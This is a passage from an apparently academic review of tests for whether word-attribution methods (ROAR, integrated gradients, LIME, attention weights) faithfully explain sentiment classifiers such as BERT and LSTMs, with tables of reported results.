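If performance stays high, either the masked words were unimportant or the remaining words carry the same information. For example, in a dataset of ten-word reviews, every positive review might contain "superb" and "wonderful", with all other words neutral. If the original classifier relies on "superb", gives the neutral words tiny accidental weights and gives no weight to "wonderful", a faithful ranking puts "superb" first and "wonderful" last.

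When ROAR masks "superb", the new classifier learns to use "wonderful" instead and still gets every review right. The ranking comes from the original classifier, so "wonderful" stays in the text until the end. Random masking removes both words from some reviews, so it lowers accuracy more than the faithful ranking does.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues' correction, recursive ROAR, computes new scores after each retraining. The second classifier relies on "wonderful", so a faithful method now ranks that word first and the next step masks it. These are the best accuracies a classifier could reach in the example:

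| Share of words masked | Random words | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested the correction, Recursive ROAR, on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR matched the curve for removing features in the correct order, while plain ROAR did worse. On a set of medical records averaging more than 2,000 tokens each, gradient scores beat random masking only under Recursive ROAR.

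### Recursive ROAR on film reviews

To compare methods, Madsen, Meade and colleagues reduce each pair of curves to one number:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

The floor is the performance with every word masked. A score of 100% means performance drops to the floor immediately, 0% means the method does no better than random masking, and a negative score means it does worse. In the synonym example, the faithful method scores −39% with plain ROAR and 78% with recursive ROAR.

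The tests used RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer. The table gives the recursive ROAR scores in percent. It has no attention scores for RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to combine the model's attention heads into one score per word.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 29.8 | – |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
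| Gradient × input | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Integrated gradients scored highest in all four columns, although their lead over attention for the LSTM on IMDb was within the margin of error. Plain gradients did reasonably well for RoBERTa but were indistinguishable from random masking for the LSTM on IMDb.

These rankings do not hold for other tasks. On bAbI-3, an artificial question-answering dataset, integrated gradients scored −27.9% for RoBERTa, while plain gradients scored 34.0%. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. They also say that integrated gradients are rarely worth the extra computing time. This seems true of their eight datasets as a whole, but not of the two sentiment datasets.

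The size of the steps matters too. An average IMDb review in this study had 181 tokens, so the researchers masked about 18 at each step before updating the scores. When they masked one token at a time, up to ten tokens, integrated gradients went from the best method for the LSTM on IMDb to the worst. This second test covers only the top of the ranking, since ten tokens are about 6% of an average review. Integrated gradients may therefore be good at finding a large group of useful words but poor at choosing the top few, which a user is most likely to look at.

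Another problem is that the masks can reveal the label. The researchers computed scores for the correct label, so a method might mask "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leave it in positive ones. The new classifier can then learn that an unmasked "bad" is a sign of a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that such leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. It can still distort comparisons between methods, because some may leak more than others.

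The 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the blurriness of an attribution map persistently biases ROAR scores. Blurriness is a property of images. The closest equivalent in text would be a method that spreads its scores over neighbouring words, and it is an open question whether that would bias the results in the same way.

### Training one classifier to handle masks

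Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by including masked texts in the classifier's training from the start. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask roughly that share of the tokens at random. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained on texts with a fixed number of masked tokens, but a test that gradually masks a whole review needs a classifier that can handle any number.

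The faithfulness test then follows recursive ROAR without retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, computes new scores for the masked text, masks another 10%, and compares the classifier's performance with its performance under random masking.

Before trusting the results, the researchers check whether the masked texts are out-of-distribution inputs:

1. They run the classifier on randomly masked validation texts and record its internal activations.
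2. They run it on test texts masked according to an attribution method.
3. They calculate how unusual the test activations are compared with the recorded ones and combine the results into one p-value.

A p-value below 0.05 counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. This second step matters because an attribution method may mask every opinion word in a review, which random masking rarely does.

Masked texts generally passed the check after masked fine-tuning, whichever attribution method was used to choose the words, but did not pass consistently after ordinary fine-tuning. A few datasets failed when every token was masked, although the classifier performed as well as could be expected on those texts. The researchers think the check was at fault, because it was built from data with few fully masked texts. They also acknowledge that passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar, only that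 the check detected nothing unusual.

Masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on intact texts. RoBERTa-base reached 94% accuracy on SST-2 and an F1 score of 95% on IMDb, though training could take about twice as many passes through the data.

### Which methods did best on the masked classifier

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested some methods in two versions. One keeps the signs, so it masks the words that most support the correct label first. The other drops the signs and masks the words with the largest effect in either direction. They also tested beam search, which looks for the order of masking that damages the prediction most. These are the scores for RoBERTa-base in percent, on the same scale as before:

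| Method | SST-2, with signs | SST-2, without signs | IMDb, with signs | IMDb, without signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | too slow | – |
| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 | 130.7 | 39.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 35.4 |
| Gradient × input | −12.2 | 23.5 | −6.2 | 24.7 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | – | 40.4 | – | 47.8 |

Scores can exceed 100% because masking only the support for the correct label can flip the prediction, as it does in "dull plot, wonderful acting". Accuracy can then fall below what the classifier would get with no words, so the versions with and without signs are not directly comparable.

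Beam search and leave-one-out choose words by masking them, and the test also masks words, so their high scores are weaker evidence that they would score highest on a different kind of test.

The poor result for gradient × input is more informative. The method matched leave-one-out in the "not bad" example, but on the trained classifier, with signs kept, it did worse than random masking, while leave-one-out did far better. The slope at the full text was evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

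Leave-one-out scores for IMDb took about 25 hours on one GPU, compared with about half an hour for gradients.

Without signs, most scores were higher than under recursive ROAR. Plain gradients, for instance, rose from 26.1% to 40.4% on SST-2 and from 25.4% to 47.8% on IMDb. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest two reasons: there is no retraining that could exploit leaked labels, and a classifier that can handle missing words may have more informative gradients. They could not separate these effects by running the same test on an ordinary classifier, because masked texts would be unfamiliar to it.

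### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning a copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original classifier on texts with up to 10% of their tokens masked at random. In the evaluation, this copy labels the masked texts, while the explanations still come from the original classifier.

By default, the test masks a random half of the words in the explanation, but never more than 10% of the whole text. In a 20-token sentence with an eight-word explanation, it therefore masks two words instead of four. The test draws 50 masks per text and measures how far accuracy falls. A matching version masks words outside the explanation, where a smaller fall is better. One retrained copy of the classifier works for every attribution method, whereas ROAR must train new classifiers for each.

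To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to integrated gradients scores. A good test should rank the noisier explanations lower. On SST-2, plain deletion already did this almost perfectly. For a small two-layer transformer, its average rank correlation with the correct order had an absolute value of 0.93, compared with 1.00 for F-Fidelity. For an LSTM, the values were 1.00 for deletion and 0.99 for F-Fidelity.

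Fine-tuning made the transformer more robust. When 10% of the tokens were masked, the original's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 73.3%, while the fine-tuned copy's fell only from 80.7% to 78.9%. The LSTM lost about three points with or without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler tests are preferable when a text classifier is already robust, and recommend first measuring its accuracy on masked texts.

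That advice is sensible, but the experiment covers only small classifiers. It also compares only a good explanation with a noisy copy of itself, and telling those apart is much easier than choosing between integrated gradients and leave-one-out. Plain deletion may work less well for larger language models, since Basu and Chakraborty's study found weak SST-2 results for them.

### The objection that a retrained model is a different model

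An explanation can be right about one classifier and wrong about another with the same accuracy. How serious this is for a test depends on which classifier supplies the scores and which one the test runs on:

| Test | Source of the scores | Classifier tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR | the original classifier | a new one for each method and share of words masked |
| Recursive ROAR | the original, then each retrained classifier | the next retrained classifier |
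| Masked fine-tuning | the classifier trained with masks | the same classifier |
| F-Fidelity | the original classifier | a fine-tuned copy |

The objection rules out using ROAR to check the explanations of a deployed classifier. Suppose a method wrongly reports that the classifier in the synonym example relies on "wonderful". Recursive ROAR masks "wonderful", and the retrained classifier can rely only on "superb". If the method explains that classifier correctly, the next step masks "superb" and accuracy falls to 50%. The final score is 78%, the same as for a method that explained the original classifier correctly.

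ROAR supports claims about the dataset. If performance falls faster when the chosen words are masked than when random words are, the chosen words carry information about the label that the remaining words cannot fully replace. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that recursive ROAR cannot evaluate a specific trained model, but say it measures faithfulness for an architecture. Even this claim is too strong, because a list of opinion words compiled without any classifier would probably beat random masking too. The IMDb results are a reason to try integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier, but they cannot show that a particular classifier labelled a review positive because of "Nancy".

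Masked fine-tuning avoids the objection if the developer deploys the same classifier that the test uses. The results then describe how the deployed classifier's output changes when reviews are masked, rather than its internal steps. The objection still applies in full if the developer trains a separate version on masked reviews only to evaluate explanations of an existing classifier.

Training with masks can change which words a classifier uses, even if its accuracy stays the same. Ordinary training may produce a classifier that relies only on "superb". Masked training includes reviews where "superb" is hidden and "wonderful" is visible, so it rewards using both. An explanation that highlights both words could be faithful to the retrained classifier but wrong about the original.

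F-Fidelity has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the copy starts from the original and trains with few masks. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the copy and the original made the same predictions, but only for images. Training with more masks made the copy more accurate on masked images but less likely to agree with the original. On SST-2, the two transformers had almost the same accuracy on intact sentences, but they may have labelled different sentences correctly or used different words.

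A developer can compare the original classifier and the retrained copy on the same reviews, both intact and lightly masked. If the two often disagree, the test is irrelevant to the original. Close agreement would make the test more credible, but it wouldn't prove that both rely on the same words. If the original is already accurate on lightly masked reviews, the developer can run the test on it directly, without a copy.

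## Tests with a known right answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that a developer who suspects a classifier of relying on names would not know which explanation method to trust. In one SST-2 sentence classified by BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. They propose training a classifier to rely on words chosen in advance, then checking which methods find those words.

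### Planting a shortcut

The test has five steps:

1. Invent a rule that links made-up tokens to labels. For example, "#0" means negative and "#1" means positive.
2. Copy some training reviews, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule, whatever the reviews say. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
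4. Run both on test reviews that all contain planted tokens.
5. Score the words in these reviews with each attribution method and see whether the planted tokens come first.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule:

- Single token: "#0" or "#1" alone decides the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

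For the rules that need two tokens, they also put only one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so the classifier has to check for both.

Step 4 checks that the classifier learned the rule. Classifiers trained with planted tokens labelled at least 99.7% of these test reviews correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The sentiment of the reviews did not help predict the labels, so the high accuracy must have come from the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

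This doesn't prove that both tokens in a pair matter equally, so a faithful method could lose marks for scoring one much higher than the other.

The test measures precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If two planted tokens rank 1st and 40th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

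### Which methods found the planted tokens

These are the precision scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model and method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDb, single | IMDb, context | IMDb, pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
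| BERT, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (unknown-word baseline) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
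| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one of two planted tokens. Gradient × input did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. A method that worked with one token did not always work with two. For the LSTM on IMDb, for example, the score for gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule required a second token as context.

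The two measures can also favour different methods. In the same case, LIME had higher precision than the gradient norm (0.66 versus 0.50), but a reader would have to go down to rank 82 on average to find both tokens with LIME, compared with rank 22 with the gradient norm.

Bastings and colleagues computed all of these results from a single training run per classifier, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference, though most of the gaps on BERT are not small.

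### How settings reorder the methods

The gradient norm and the gradient mean summarise the same gradient vectors. The norm, which is the length of each vector, is the best method for BERT. The mean, which averages each vector's coordinates, is one of the worst, probably because positive and negative coordinates cancel. When "gradients" are reported to fail on BERT, the test may therefore have used only a bad way of summarising them.

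For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered most. On IMDb with a single planted token, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zero vectors and 0.28 with the padding token. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds lowered the mask-token result from 0.99 to 0.80. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient × input on every BERT test. One possible reason is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Shrinking the vector therefore has almost no effect until it reaches zero, so the path to a zero baseline adds no information. This would also explain why gradient × input fails on BERT but works on an LSTM, which has no such rescaling.

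LIME's precision depends on how it removes words. For BERT on SST-2 with a token in context, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token worked better than the mask token because BERT had seen only the former during fine-tuning.

### Weaker cues that look like ordinary words

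Made-up tokens that always decide the label are an extreme case. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues of varying strength in Yelp reviews and computed SHAP values for a BERT classifier on 100 test reviews. The values for the planted words shrank as the words' link with the label weakened. A faithful method should show this pattern if the classifier also relied on those words less.

In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues tested attribution methods on actors' names they had planted in IMDb reviews. They made two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one containing a name they had planted in negative reviews and the other containing a random name. A good method should give the planted name a larger absolute score than the random name.

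LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution (HTA), separated the two groups of names better than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap between the groups than LIME did, relative to the spread of the scores, so a developer could choose a cut-off more easily. HTA selects the attention heads that push the output most strongly towards a label. For each token, it then multiplies each selected head's attention weight by the amount of label information that head would read from the token. This takes one run of the model per review, while LIME used 3,000 runs.

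But HTA had an advantage because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names. The right answer is also less certain than with made-up tokens. Most positive reviews kept their label despite the planted name, so a low score for the name may be correct where it had little effect. A stricter test would compare each score with the change in log-odds when the name is swapped.

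Real cues rarely predict the class perfectly, and classifiers also learn imperfect ones. In one test, a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training data, and 80% of its occurrences were in reviews of one class. The name still lowered accuracy by 4% on reviews of the other class that contained it.

### Making everything else useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, go further and remove the original link between text and label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A two-label classifier that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

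max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, no classifier can expect to beat 50% without the cue. One that reaches 97% must be using it.

For text, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

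They also built a harder dataset in which only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label, and those in the first half were decoys. Over eleven runs, the useful articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the figures imply about 12.6% for the decoys. This is strong evidence against treating attention weights as word scores in this kind of model. It does not show that attention was irrelevant to the prediction, because an LSTM's vector at one word also carries information from neighbouring words.

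Two classifiers that select a rationale before predicting did much better. With obvious cues, their rationales contained nearly as many articles as possible, except in one setting. With decoys, they still chose almost only articles, but some were decoys unrelated to the label, so a reader would wrongly conclude that these words mattered.

Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on images, so their text results cannot confirm or contradict Bastings and colleagues' ranking of methods. Their text classifiers also no longer judge sentiment, because the labels are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the beer. Bastings and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee so that their classifier still does its original task.

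### Joining texts of different classes

Hybrid documents can be used to test an existing classifier, whereas planting a cue requires training a new one. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) split Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffled them and joined them in groups of ten. If the classifier labels a hybrid document positive, the word that the explanation method scores highest for "positive" should come from a positive review.

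The test covered five recurrent and convolutional networks and about 7,500 hybrid documents. A random word came from the right class 66–70% of the time, probably because the class with more sentences usually decided the prediction. Integrated gradients picked a word from the right class in 84–90% of cases, and LRP did so in 84–92%. The best method, a version of LIME that queries the classifier on passages of up to six words, reached 91–94%.

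The gradient's L2 norm scored 61–70%, no better than chance. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the norm having no sign. In the planted tests, one cue dominates the prediction, so finding the most influential token is enough. A hybrid document contains strong evidence for both labels, so a method needs the sign to tell which label a token supports.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, score all the words instead of only the top one. They join two or four texts, half of them from the class to be explained, and calculate the share of the total score that falls in the right place:

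TextFocus = (positive scores in texts of that class + negative scores in the others) / (all scores)

TextFocus uses the absolute value of each score and divides each text's total by its length. For example, suppose the explained class is positive and the method scores "a wonderful film" as 0, +0.9 and −0.3, and "a dull mess" as 0, −0.6 and +0.3. The +0.9 and the −0.6 count as correct because the positive score is in the positive text and the negative score is in the negative text, so TextFocus is 1.5 / 2.1 = 0.71. Random scores give about 0.5.

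The test used DistilBERT classifiers, with four sentences per text for SST-2 and two reviews for IMDb:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients (unknown-word baseline) | 0.918 | 0.830 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 |
| Gradient (mean), gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares the input with a baseline, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the two. Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall, but LIME did slightly better on IMDb. The result for gradients applies only to the mean, which also failed in the earlier planted tests on BERT.

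### What hybrid tests assume about the classifier

Nobody knows which words the classifier uses in a hybrid text. Mariotti and colleagues assume that the evidence for a class lies in the texts of that class and the evidence against it lies in the others. To make this assumption more likely to hold, they use only texts that the classifier labels correctly on their own. A correct label means that the classifier had some basis for it, but other influential words in the text may still count against it. For example, a positive review may criticise the ending, and the test penalises a faithful method that gives this criticism a negative score.

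The assumption also fails if a classifier uses the absence of praise as evidence that a sentence is negative, because it could then label a negative sentence correctly without using any of its negative words.

Joining texts can change how the classifier processes them, since attention can connect words across the boundary. Mariotti and colleagues checked for this by repeating one SST-2 sentence several times in the same text. Integrated gradients ranked its words very similarly in every copy, with an average overlap score of about 0.9. This test did not include sentences that contradict each other, since every copy was the same. Mariotti and colleagues also swapped the order of sentences from different classes and found no significant change.

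In another check, they replaced the trained SST-2 classifier with one that had random weights. The average for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so a high score depends on what the classifier has learned. But a fixed list of opinion words would probably pass both this test and the retraining tests. The planted tests do not have this weakness, because "#0" has no meaning outside the classifier's training data.

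### Editing restaurant reviews

A tester can measure the effect of natural sentiment by changing what a review says about one subject and running the classifier again. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews in this way. Each edit changed or removed the review's opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and left the rest alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset has 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

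The right answer for one edit is the difference between two outputs:

effect of the edit = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Here f is the classifier's list of probabilities for the five ratings. An explanation method has to predict this difference, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual differences. For BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change in service raised it by 1.42.

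The simplest baseline finds a different, real review with the same opinions that the edited review would have, and uses the classifier's output for that review as the prediction. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar real review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average difference between groups of reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
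| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

S-Learner is a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four opinions. INLP erases an opinion from the classifier's internal vectors, and CausaLM trains a second model to ignore it. TCAV measures how the output changes when the internal vector moves in a direction associated with the opinion. ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for the opinions instead of words.

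Abraham and colleagues conclude that their baseline best captures the direction and size of effects. It clearly leads on size, but INLP matches it on direction, and S-Learner has a lower combined error. More strikingly, several methods were no better than random guessing on at least one measure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM because, unlike the baseline and S-Learner, they are not given what the edit is meant to change or in which direction. TCAV gives the same output whether an edit praises the food or criticises it, so it cannot be right in both cases.

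Each edit is also only one way of making the intended change. In 176 cases, two edited versions had the same starting text and the same goal. Their star ratings usually differed by at most one star but were not always equal, so some of a method's error may come from the wording of the edit.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace human editors with a language model. They write down how the facts behind a text depend on each other, then change one fact, update the facts that depend on it and have the model rewrite the text with everything else fixed. The tester therefore knows which facts changed. The datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence, not sentiment. Across five classifiers and language models, the best methods again found similar existing texts, this time by comparing the internal vectors of a model fine-tuned on the dataset, but the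 researchers still report substantial room for improvement.

None of the methods in the restaurant study scores individual words. The study shows that a method can fail to predict the effect of a natural change in opinion, but not whether LIME or integrated gradients would fail too.

### From planted cues to ordinary sentiment

Some natural cues closely resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A few tokens in a fixed order determined the label, much as in the ordered-pair test. The results from planted cues are therefore directly relevant to finding natural cues of this kind.

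Most reviews have no such cue. Suppose a planted token adds 6 to the log-odds and the ordinary opinion words add between 0.3 and 0.9 each. A method whose scores are wrong by up to 0.5 will always rank the planted token first. In a review without that token, the same method could rank the weakest opinion word above the strongest. A method can therefore identify planted tokens with near-perfect precision and still rank ordinary words poorly.

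Ordinary reviews also contain redundant words, which a test with a single planted cue does not cover. On the hybrid Yelp documents, leave-one-out chose a word from the right class 61% of the time for the convolutional network, compared with 66% for random words. Deleting seven words at a time raised the 61% to 70%, probably because leave-one-out misses redundant words.

A classifier may also combine evidence at a later position in the text. In reviews without planted names, HTA gave the "10" in "4/10" a higher score than the "4", since GPT-2 reads from left to right and the rating is clear only at the end. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if the model gathers a sentence's meaning at the final full stop, HTA could highlight the full stop. Tests with planted names would not reveal this error, because a name carries its information in its own tokens.

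Failing a planted test is more informative than passing one. If a method cannot find a token that decides every label, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a weaker cue in the same kind of classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend running such a test before explaining the real model. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on an actor's name could plant a different name in the training data, vary how strongly it predicts the label, and train the same type of classifier each time to find out how weak the cue can become before the method misses it.

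## Attention weights and sparse attention

Most of the methods tested so far calculate word scores after the classifier has labelled a text. A classifier with an attention layer already computes one non-negative weight per token while labelling the text, and the weights add up to one. These weights can be used as candidate word scores without extra computation, and they are part of the classifier's computation rather than an estimate of it. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), who wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and lists several other papers that make similar claims.

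The classifiers in the dispute that followed were not transformers. They had a single attention layer and worked as follows:

1. A bidirectional LSTM goes through the text once in each direction and produces one vector per position, called a hidden state.
2. The attention layer gives each hidden state a raw score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights.
3. The classifier multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.
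4. An output layer converts the sum into a probability.

Because the output layer is linear on the log-odds scale, we can write (leaving out the bias)

log-odds = sum over positions of (attention weight × value)

where the value is the log-odds that the output layer would give to that hidden state alone. A display of attention weights leaves out the values, so it cannot show whether a position pushed the prediction up or down. It also labels each position with the word that stands there, although the hidden state carries information from other words too.

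### Weak correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they would agree with other measures of importance, and changing them would change the output.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by the absolute size of the gradient and by leave-one-out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation. The table gives the average τ, with a range where positive and negative texts differed:

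| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, without the LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put roughly two thirds of all word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. In the last column, a simpler network replaces the LSTM and computes each hidden state from only one word. Agreement is much higher in that column, which suggests that much of the disagreement with the LSTM arises because it mixes information from different words.

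Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking by importance is mostly noise, and this could lower τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Across their datasets, those two agreed better with each other than with attention. They also concede that attention might agree with the other measures about the top few words.

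For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative IMDb review, the classifier attended mostly to "waste", in "what a waste of time". They found other weights that focused on "was" and still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in most datasets, they found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They concluded that such alternatives are equally plausible explanations, so displaying the original weights is misleading.

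It isn't surprising that other attention weights can give the same output. If a text has three positions with values of +3, +1 and −1, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give log-odds of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two sets put weight on entirely different positions. An average IMDb review in this study has 179 tokens, each with a weight, but only one output to keep constant. If the LSTM has spread information about the label to every position, so that all the values are near +4, any weights will give log-odds near 4.

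Jain and Wallace draw their conclusion too quickly, as the bag-of-words classifier illustrates. Its log-odds of 0.6 for "dull plot, wonderful acting" are the sum of a bias and four word weights. Countless other sets of four weights would give the same sum, but the original weights still describe exactly what the classifier did. The experiment refutes the claim that the classifier would have produced another label if it had attended to other positions, but not the claim that it used the weights it computed.

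### Which alternatives count

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. They argue that training fits the attention layer and the rest of the classifier to each other, which is ignored when new weights are searched for separately for each text. A fair alternative would be a complete classifier that makes the same predictions on the whole dataset with different attention weights.

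They trained such a classifier, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no token in common. With one setting, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.62 on both SST and IMDb, while its probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.04 and 0.02 on average. Such adversaries are therefore possible, though on IMDb they were less extreme than the alternatives found text by text.

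Wiegreffe and Pinter also wanted to know whether the weights pick out useful words. They trained a word-by-word classifier, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and imposed attention weights on it from outside. These are the F1 scores for the positive class:

| Classifier | Attention weights | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | learned | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | equal for all positions | 0.822 | 0.879 |
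| Adversary (LSTM) | learned, but different from the original's | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word | equal for all positions | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word | its own | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word | from the original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word | from the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Giving every word the same attention weight lowered the LSTM's score on SST by only 0.009. If a classifier hardly needs its attention layer, the attention weights cannot explain much of its success. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets for this reason and called SST borderline.

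The word-by-word classifier did better with the ordinary LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. They were also stable on SST, where eight classifiers trained from different random starting points attended to much the same words. But as with the retraining tests, the word-by-word classifier's improvement shows only that the highlighted words carry information about sentiment.

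I think the adversary's results are the most informative in the table. Its weights made the word-by-word classifier less accurate, yet the adversary was about as accurate as the original. It must have stored the sentiment in the hidden states of words that carry little sentiment themselves. Its attention weights correctly show which hidden states it used, but they would mislead anyone who read them as word scores. Ordinary training did not produce such a classifier here, but the attention mechanism does not rule one out.

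The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and part of the dispute is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, and people have to judge them. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that finding diverse weights for the same prediction is a problem, and they say their own adversaries should make anyone looking for one true explanation cautious.

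Later work has not settled the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention weights are incorrect, and propose "efficient attention", which isolates the components of the attention weights that affect the output. The evidence for language models is mixed. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, attention was little better than random words on SST-2 but often much better on IMDb.

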